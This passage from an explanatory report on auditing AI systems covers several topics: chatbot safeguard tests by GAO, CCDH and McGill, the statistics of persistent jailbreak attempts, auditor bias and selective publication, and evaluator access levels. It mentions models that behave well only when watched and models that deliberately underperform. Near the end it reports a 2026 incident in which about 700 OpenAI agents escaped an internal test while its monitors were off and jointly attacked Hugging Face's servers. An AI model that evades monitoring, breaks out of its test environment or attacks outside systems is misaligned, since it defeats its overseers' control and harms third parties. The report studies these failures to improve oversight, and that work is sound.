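Brazilek and Ornament want to exploit these mistakes by making real use look more like a test, so that a model that behaves well only when it is watched could never be sure it was unwatched. This might restrain a model that hides its aims, but it could backfire with models like the six in OpenAI's comparison, which behaved worse in tests than in real use.

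Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes instead that companies remove descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods from the text that models train on. Cam thinks this is technically feasible but says the case for it still rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing these descriptions would help less with scenarios that a model recognises because they are implausible.

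## What is attacked and how persistently: safeguards in chatbots

A company can measure how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests, while an outsider may care only whether a determined person eventually gets an answer. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans from four popular chatbots. All four blocked the investigators at some point but eventually gave them a plan that GAO judged viable. A chatbot that refuses almost every harmful request can still give a persistent user what they want.

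### Average failures and persistent users

Companies usually test a safeguard on a fixed set of requests that the model should not fully answer. Another AI model then checks each answer against the company's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on a model released that August, gives the share of answers that broke no rule. This share is useful for comparing versions of a model, because every version is tested on the same requests. It also gives an estimate of how often users will get a harmful answer, if the test requests resemble theirs.

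Someone who wants a particular answer can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 200 attempts on average, so it scores 99.5% on the company's test. A person who makes 500 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once, so the company's score and an outsider's report of a failure can both be accurate.

Averages also make very different safeguards look alike. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on requests about violence that used known tricks for getting around refusals. The fast version passed 94.8% of the time and the slower reasoning version 99.9%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. If each attempt were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting a harmful answer from the fast version after 13 tries, but would need about 700 with the reasoning version.

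Real attempts are not independent. People learn from refusals, so a skilled attacker may need far fewer than 500 attempts. But a model may refuse some requests however often a person repeats them, and companies can suspend suspicious accounts. If a company suspended every account after 20 attempts, each account would have less than a 10% chance of beating the safeguard that fails once in 200. A test with a fixed set of requests usually leaves out both learning and suspensions.

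### GPT-5 and its predecessor

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the company's safety rules allow, an approach called "safe completion". Its earlier models had learned either to help fully or to refuse outright. GPT-5 might, for instance, explain a dangerous subject in general terms and leave out the details. OpenAI reported that this approach had improved safety.

The system card reported less positive results for the fast model, which replaced GPT-4o and answered most questions in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, this model was significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illegal acts but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI judged the sexual content that broke its rules to be of low severity.

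In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*.

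OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, rather than through ChatGPT, which has additional protections. It also said the study did not reflect changes from early October, including an updated model, parental controls and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. Amazon had likewise objected to both the product and the version tested in the audits of its face software.

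OpenAI's objection about the API is a fair criticism of how CCDH presented its result. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's statement as a claim about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". If OpenAI was right about the API, CCDH had not tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

### Whether 11 more harmful answers mean anything

CCDH's figures are also weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. The two models differed by 11 answers, or 9.2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error would be about 6.5 points and z about 1.4, so two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

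The samples were not really independent, because both models got the same prompts. A paired test takes account of this by using only the prompts on which the models differed. Let b be the number of prompts to which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and c the number to which only GPT-4o did. Then:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

CCDH's totals give b − c, which is 11, but not b + c. If b was 15 and c was 4, z would be about 2.5 and the difference would be significant. If b was 40 and c was 29, z would be about 1.3 and the difference would not be significant. An auditor needs the results for each prompt to tell which case is closer to the truth.

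The gap between 99% and 9% is far too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. An offer to continue could lead a vulnerable person further into danger, or it could be supportive. The two sides may also have disagreed about which answers were harmful. CCDH objected that GPT-5 often put a warning next to dangerous content, whereas safe completion allows a model to answer part of a risky request. Whichever model was worse, CCDH found about half of each model's answers harmful.

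OpenAI later published figures that partly support CCDH's concern. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update of 3 October, which came 11 days before CCDH's statement. The table shows how often answers broke OpenAI's rules:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
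| Possible delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |

OpenAI deliberately used difficult cases, and it built the tests for delusions and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The failure rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary conversations, and ordinary users would probably notice a smaller improvement than the tests show. Still, the August version had real faults in an area that CCDH examined. The addendum doesn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was worse.

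### Whether an app is safer than its API

OpenAI's reply assumed that a model is safer inside ChatGPT than through the API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* on a related subject, the encouragement of delusions and conspiracy theories. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the chat interface, with an AI model playing the user. Two research assistants graded every answer for behaviours such as flattery, treating a delusion as true and suggesting outside help.

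GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. This supports OpenAI's point that API results don't carry over to ChatGPT. But GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat interface than through the API, so an auditor can't assume the chat interface is always safer.

In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. This agrees with OpenAI's self-audit, which found GPT-5 much less prone to flattery, but CCDH found GPT-5 worse. Both outside audits could be right, since a new model can handle delusions better and questions about self-harm worse. However, the sample was small, with 14 conversations in each condition, and the two graders agreed only moderately. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

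Tests of ordinary ability also give different results through the API and the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API.

CCDH's next study used consumer accounts, so OpenAI could not object this time that CCDH had bypassed the app. With the broadcaster CNN, CCDH posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and asked for help planning violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. The other eight, including ChatGPT, assisted in over half of their responses, GMA Network reported. The study covered a different subject, however, and did not retest the comparison with GPT-4o.

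### A Canadian test of both

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, June 2026), from McGill University, is the closest test of the point at issue in the GPT-5 dispute. The researchers ran the same tests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in both the API and the consumer app. They also tested Meta AI, which had no public API. The tests covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including inciting violence and encouraging children to harm themselves.

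An AI model played a user determined to get a harmful answer, in conversations of up to 20 turns, and another AI model scored how fully the chatbot complied. Neither came from a company under test. Steel and colleagues used ten harmful goals in English and French and tried each three times, which made 60 conversations per system. The chatbots complied fully in these shares of conversations:

| Chatbot | API | Consumer app |
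|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

ChatGPT's fall from 62% to 38% is probably too large to be chance. It could reflect the added protections OpenAI claims or a difference in models, since the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. Steel and colleagues couldn't tell which explained the fall. Running GPT-5.3-mini without the app's protections would separate the two.

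There was no sign that Gemini's app added protection, though its API and app also used different models. Of the three, only Claude used the same model, Haiku 4.5, in both. Its figures were one conversation in 60 through the API and four in 60 in the app, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model refused so much on its own that the app had little left to block.

These results support OpenAI's view that an audit of ChatGPT should test ChatGPT, but they don't justify giving a company credit for protections that nobody outside it has measured. An API test is also relevant because other companies build products on the API, and those products may not have the app's protections.

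Meta AI's low figure has a different weakness. Its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. A chatbot that refused every conversation would score 0% on this test. Steel and colleagues did not measure how often the products wrongly blocked harmless requests, and they acknowledge that a full assessment would need to measure this.

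The researchers tried every combination of system, goal and language three times, which comes close to measuring persistence. In 27% of the 140 combinations, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The chatbots complied in 145 of the 420 conversations, or 35%. These figures imply that at least one of the three attempts succeeded in 44% to 52% of the combinations. If every attempt had been independent with a 35% chance of success, the share would have been about 72%.

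Repeated attempts therefore helped the simulated user, but less than the formula predicts, as with GPT-5's repeated runs on FrontierMath. Where the results varied, a single refusal would have falsely reassured an auditor. Some of the variation arose because the simulated user wrote new messages on each attempt.

The choice of harms could also have reversed an auditor's verdict on whether Gemini had become safer. When Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests on it. The simulated user's overall success rate barely changed, rising from 58% to 62%. But its success on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while its success on bullying children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

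Steel and colleagues also checked whether chatbots referred users to a crisis line or similar resource. The chatbots did so in 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm, but in three of those 49 they still complied fully with the harmful request. An auditor who counted referrals as safe answers would have missed these three failures. CCDH had criticised similar responses that put warnings beside dangerous content.

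The whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, not counting the researchers' time or their own computer. At that price, outsiders can afford to repeat such tests whenever a company changes its product.

### Four covert tests

GAO tested fewer cases with far more effort. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators chose the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

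Each platform's safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past them every time with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

This establishes that people could defeat the safeguards on all four products as they stood that spring. One success per product is enough to prove that, however high its average refusal rate. The tests don't show how often a typical attempt would succeed. Twelve hours is enough time for many requests, so a platform could have refused 99% of them and still failed.

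Four successes out of four are also weak evidence about any one product. If each platform had a 50% chance of resisting for the whole test, all four would fail about 6% of the time, so the true success rate of such efforts is probably above half. But ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once, and even a platform that resisted 90% of such efforts would fail a single test one time in ten. GAO also withheld which platform produced which plan, and even the full results could not rank the platforms fairly because none faced both scenarios.

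How much the chatbots added to the danger is harder to establish. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group working without AI, as in the uplift trials. GAO and its experts also had to judge whether the plans were viable, since nobody could safely carry them out.

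Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. The point about layers has some merit, because a company might detect a dangerous user and alert the police even after its chatbot has given harmful help. GAO tested only whether investigators could get a plan, so its results don't show whether a company would have stopped someone from using it.

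All four companies also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The tests can't confirm or refute that, because GAO ran them on the earlier versions. GAO could repeat the tests, preferably several times on each platform, but it would need to vary its methods, because it shared its findings with the companies on request, and a company that had blocked only the original techniques would pass an identical test.

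## How far analysts differ without a stake, and what payment and selective publication add

The four chatbot companies had products to defend when they replied to GAO, but analysts with nothing to gain also disagree, sometimes widely. A reader needs to know how far apart such analysts usually end up before blaming loyalty or money for any further disagreement between auditors.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question

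In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under in their professional careers. Two raters who didn't know the question had rated the skin tone of most players from photographs. The teams knew their work would be public, and they had little reason to prefer either answer.

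The organisers expressed the results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean that skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed on significance 44% of the time.

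Most of the teams were closer together than that range suggests. The two highest estimates were extremely uncertain, and the data behind the 2.93 were compatible with anything from 0.11 to 79. Half of the teams fell between 1.21 and 1.39, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Some teams, though, reported far too little uncertainty. One estimated the ratio at 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values compatible with the data) of 1.00 to 1.03. Another estimated 1.71, with an interval of 1.70 to 1.72. They can't both be right, because they analyzed the same players. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but assumes that the analyst's method is correct.

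The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Teams with more expertise did not agree more closely, and methods that other teams rated highly gave about the same median result as methods they rated poorly. The correlation between team leaders' initial opinions and their teams' results was only 0.14, but with 29 teams the true correlation could be as high as 0.49, so this is weak evidence that opinions don't matter.

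An earlier round of peer review had left one source of disagreement in place, and it came to light only after the teams saw each other's results. A team leader noticed that some teams might have found no effect because they controlled for a player's club and league. This control was doubtful because the data recorded only a player's current club, while the red cards covered his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

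Some of the spread may have arisen because the organisers stated the question imprecisely, which is one of the explanations Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) raised when they reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* A team that asks whether dark-skinned players get more red cards needs different controls from a team that asks whether referees punish the same foul differently.

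### What happened when economists had less freedom

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested that explanation by taking away researchers' choices one at a time. They asked 146 teams to estimate how much DACA, an American programme for some immigrants who arrived illegally as children, raised the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Everyone who finished got $2,000 and co-authorship, whatever they found.

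Each team did the task three times. In the first round they could choose almost everything except the source of the data. In the second, the organisers prescribed which people to compare. In the third, the organisers also supplied a dataset they had already cleaned. The estimates below are in percentage points, with more precise results weighted more heavily. The last row is calculated from the row above it.

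| | Free choice | Prescribed comparison | Prescribed comparison and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Teams with a significant result | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Chance that two teams give opposite verdicts | 34% | 48% | 46% |

Prescribing the comparison did not help at first, mostly because teams didn't carry it out correctly. Only 20% to 25% of them matched the definition of eligible people exactly. Most of the mismatches were small, but a few teams' code selected non-veterans when the instructions called for military veterans, probably because the teams misread a codebook. When the organisers supplied clean data, the range containing the middle half of the estimates narrowed from 4.0 points to 2.4.

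This is decent but not conclusive evidence that data preparation, which readers of an audit rarely see, causes much of the disagreement. The fall in the overall variance was not statistically significant. A few teams still reported extreme figures in the last round, from minus 81 points to plus 65, and those outliers dominate the variance.

The teams' estimates also rose as they converged, and most in the last round were higher than most in the first. Similar estimates from two auditors using an agreed method therefore don't show that the method is right. Although the estimates were closer in the last round, the verdicts disagreed more often. The prescribed comparison used far fewer people, which made the standard errors larger and left many results statistically insignificant.

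Peer review made no detectable difference, but revising was optional and most researchers didn't do it. Experience and background didn't explain the results either. A team's estimate in the first round barely predicted its estimate in the third, with a correlation of 0.02. If some researchers had consistently leaned towards a high or low answer, that correlation should have been larger. By contrast, an analyst who works for one side has a reason to lean the same way every time.

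### Experts who think they work for one side

American courts often hear from psychologists hired by the prosecution or the defence. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) reports that in real cases about whether to keep sex offenders confined, experts for the state had given offenders much higher psychopathy scores than experts for the defence. The gap could arise because working for one side changes an expert's judgement, or because lawyers hire experts who already agree with them.

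The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with two colleagues, separated these explanations in an experiment published in 2013. They trained 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in the usual tests, then paid 108 of them to score offenders' files for what looked like a real job. Each expert met an actual attorney, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts did not know that they were all scoring the same four files.

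Experts on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores than those on the defence side. The gap between the two sides' averages varied by file and test, reaching 0.85 standard deviations at its largest. With a gap that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The two sides' scores still overlapped a great deal, and Murrie stressed that not every expert was biased.

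The effect was clearer on a psychopathy checklist that relies on the expert's judgement than on a more standardised tool for predicting new offences. An auditor who counts cars that exceed a limit probably has less room to please a client than one who decides whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

The experiment compared the two sides only with each other, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't separate the effect of feeling part of a team from the effect of hoping for more work. But because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, the difference can't be explained by lawyers picking sympathetic experts.

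In practice, experts also sort themselves before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen said they would take death penalty cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any side. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and most recipients did not respond, but it suggests that self-selection could add to any effect of being hired.

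Experts can also favour a side after they have settled on a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators about the more standardised tool. Evaluators turn its score into a probability by comparing the offender with one of several reference groups, which they choose. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour choices that made the risk look as low as possible. Two experts could therefore agree on every item of the test and still give the court different probabilities.

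Later experiments have found weaker effects. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation was credible. Each participant was told they had been hired by the defence, by a lawyer for the alleged victim or by the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation. A structured method for weighing rival explanations did not remove this difference. Half the participants were students, and all did the task online for a voucher worth a few euros, so their loyalty was probably much weaker than that of a professional whose income depends on lawyers.

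These results apply to adversarial audits as well as self-audits, because outside auditors may also work for an interested party, as the experts on both sides of the Google pay lawsuit did.

### Who pays the auditor

The state of Gujarat in western India requires heavily polluting factories to have a certified firm measure their pollution three times a year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays it, so these audits are close to self-audits even though the law demands them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

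- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

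Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look implausible, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Some auditors probably took no measurements. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

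Part of the gap could have arisen without false reporting, because the plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, whereas the engineers arrived without warning. But plants in the reformed system also knew the audit date, and their auditors made about 80% fewer false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the scheme.

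The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The change in who paid should not get all the credit for this. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They estimated that measuring honestly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A typical auditor who cared only about money would therefore have taken the higher fee and kept inventing figures unless he saw the checks as a threat. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped,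 though their timing was not random.

OpenAI's rule against tying its outside testers' pay to the result therefore covers only part of what Gujarat changed, because the company still chooses its testers and decides whether to invite them back. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with evaluators of AI models, so it is uncertain how much this matters for AI.

### Publishing the best of many results

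An auditor can shift a result by publishing only the most favourable of several analyses. Suppose the true difference between two groups is zero, and a company runs 20 independent analyses with equal standard errors and publishes the one that suits it best. The estimates will form a bell curve around zero, and the most favourable will on average be 1.87 standard errors away from zero. If a critic also runs 20 such analyses and publishes the least favourable, the two published results will differ by about 3.7 standard errors on average.

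Analyses of the same data are not independent, and this shrinks the gap. Think of each estimate as the sum of luck that all the analyses share, because they use the same people, and luck that belongs to one analysis alone. Choosing among the analyses can exploit only the second kind. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the estimates, the gap becomes:

gap = 3.7 × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between analyses | Average gap, in standard errors |
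|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |

A gap of 1.2 standard errors can easily move a borderline result across the threshold for significance. The formula assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance, but real methods can also differ systematically, as they did in the Swiss pay data.

In the football study, the teams' estimates varied by about as much as the typical team's standard error. An analyst who wanted to clear the referees could have published an estimate of 0.96, and one who wanted to accuse them could have published 1.48. Each estimate came from a reputable type of regression with two control variables, and the two are about four standard errors apart. The spread is visible because the teams had no such motive and published everything.

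*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. A handful of companies could test several private versions of a model there and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions received independent scores, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level through luck alone.

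Meta's versions surely differed in quality, so the best scorer may have deserved part of its lead. Picking the best version is a sensible way to develop a product, but its score becomes misleading when readers compare it with the score of a company that tested only one version. New votes after the release would gradually remove the effect of luck from the score if the company released the same version it had tested. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes competing models, so this was an adversarial audit by people with a stake of their own.

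### When opposing sides bring out the truth

Courts still rely on opposing sides, and economists have worked out when that makes sense. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied people who can hide evidence but can't forge it. For example, a company might have given its product a safety score from 1 to 10, which it can show to a regulator or withhold. A regulator who knows that the score exists can assume the worst about any company that stays silent. A company with a 10 will then show its score, and so will a company with a 9, because silence would make it look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its score, so the regulator learns the truth from a single interested party.

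That argument requires the regulator to be sceptical and to know what evidence the company could have shown. If the regulator is more trusting, competition between the company and a critic can make up for it. When the two have the same evidence and want opposite decisions, whichever of them the evidence favours will present it, so the regulator doesn't have to be clever as long as it is willing to listen to both.

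The conditions often fail in audit disputes. The critic may not have the evidence, as when the West Virginia team could not see Volkswagen's software. The evidence may be forged, as in Gujarat, where engineers' checks made lying riskier. Both sides may want the same answer, which is likely when a company picks an auditor who hopes to be picked again. A regulator who sees one favourable analysis can't hold 19 others against the company without knowing they exist.

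Even with perfect access, one side can miss an error. The theory assumes that each side knows what its evidence shows, but Northpointe overlooked the error in ProPublica's published COMPAS data.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who would look for the evidence. Searching takes effort, and in their model the reward for it can depend only on the decision. Suppose a regulator hires one neutral investigator to look for evidence both for and against a product, and pays a bonus if the findings justify a change of policy. An investigator who has found a danger will stop there, because finding reassuring evidence as well would leave policy unchanged and lose the bonus. If the regulator hires two advocates instead, each has a reason to keep searching for one kind of evidence.

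Advocates search harder for evidence, but one who finds evidence for the other side will want to hide it. Whether the extra searching is worth that risk depends on how likely the opponent is to find the same evidence. Self-audits and adversarial audits already divide the work roughly as opposing advocates would, but the two sides are seldom equally equipped.

Unequal resources also bias the average of the two sides' figures. If each side publishes the most favourable of 20 analyses, the biases cancel on average. But if a company can choose among 100 independent analyses and its critic among five, the company's figure will be off by about 2.5 standard errors in its own favour, and the critic's by about 1.2 in the opposite direction. The midpoint will then favour the company by about two-thirds of a standard error.

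### What to believe after a pass and a fail

A reader who knows roughly how often each kind of audit is wrong can do better than give the two equal weight. Suppose 20% of systems of a certain type are unsafe. Self-audits pass 99% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones. Adversarial audits fail 40% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones. These invented rates describe a lenient insider and an outsider who is quick to find fault.

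Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe. The self-audit passes 140 of these, and if the two audits' errors are independent, the adversarial audit then fails 95% of the 140, or 133. The other 800 systems are safe. The self-audit passes 792 of them, and the adversarial audit fails 40% of those, or about 317. So about 450 systems get a pass from the insider and a fail from the outsider, and 133 of them are unsafe:

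133 / (133 + 317) ≈ 30%

The two results together raise the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 30%. The outsider's fail alone would have raised it to 37%, so the insider's pass was worth something, but not much. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Self-audit | Adversarial audit | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 1.5% |
| Pass | Fail | 30% |
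| Fail | Pass | 38% |
| Fail | Fail | 95% |

An audit is most informative when its result goes against the auditor's usual tendency. A failed self-audit alone would raise the chance from 20% to 88%, and a passed adversarial audit alone would lower it from 20% to 2%. The most common disagreement, a passed self-audit and a failed adversarial audit, changes the estimate so little because each auditor would often report that result anyway.

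Assuming that the two audits' errors are independent makes little difference here. With these pass rates, even the strongest possible link between the errors would leave the chance that the system is unsafe between 29% and 31%. The outsider's false alarm rate matters far more. If adversarial audits failed only 10% of safe systems, the chance after a pass and a fail would be 63%. If they failed 80%, it would be 17%, which is lower than before either audit.

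Selective publication changes that rate without the reader knowing. Suppose the outsider runs three independent audits of the same system, each with the original error rates, and publishes a failure if any of them finds one. The share of safe systems with a published failure rises from 40% to 78%. If the self-audit passes and the outsider publishes a failure, the chance that the system is unsafe is then about 18%, barely above the 15% after the self-audit's pass alone.

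## What outsiders are allowed to see inside AI companies

An outside auditor's error rate depends partly on what the company lets the auditor see. In August 2026, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The outside researchers described the models' behaviour more fully. But most of what the public learned about OpenAI's mistakes came from OpenAI itself, because the agreed terms excluded that subject from the outside investigation.

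### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe what evaluators get, covering access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access adds the rest and lets evaluators train the model further. The information can include the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

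| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

As in other capability tests, a success at AL1 proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). At AL2, the tester could read the 0.1% probability directly and calculate that a million such requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. Reading probabilities works best for short answers, because a model can word a long plan in countless ways.

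The extra information at AL2 also makes it possible to reconcile conflicting results, because an evaluator can use the same version, tools and number of attempts as the company.

AL3 best supports the claim that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a task, evaluators can train it on similar tasks and try again. If it still fails, refusal or deliberate underperformance is a less likely explanation, though still possible. Such access mattered less in the audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, but they used small classifiers with no concealed behavior.

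Even AL3 mostly concerns the model, and Apollo Research points out that many risks depend just as much on the company's procedures and controls. An evaluator with complete access to the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, could not have learned from the model that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test where the incident began.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

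Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the outsiders' is 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

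| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July onward |
| Scale | Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Emphasis | Causes, missed warnings and remedies | What the agents did, and their reasoning |

The outside figures changed the public's understanding of the incident. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasts the 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a "swarm" but doesn't give the number of agents in it. The number of attackers doesn't conflict with the number of servers they reached, since these measure different things.

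The outsiders' count depended on which records OpenAI gave them. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the researchers noted this kind of limitation in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This makes it fairly credible that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined the attack, as they found.

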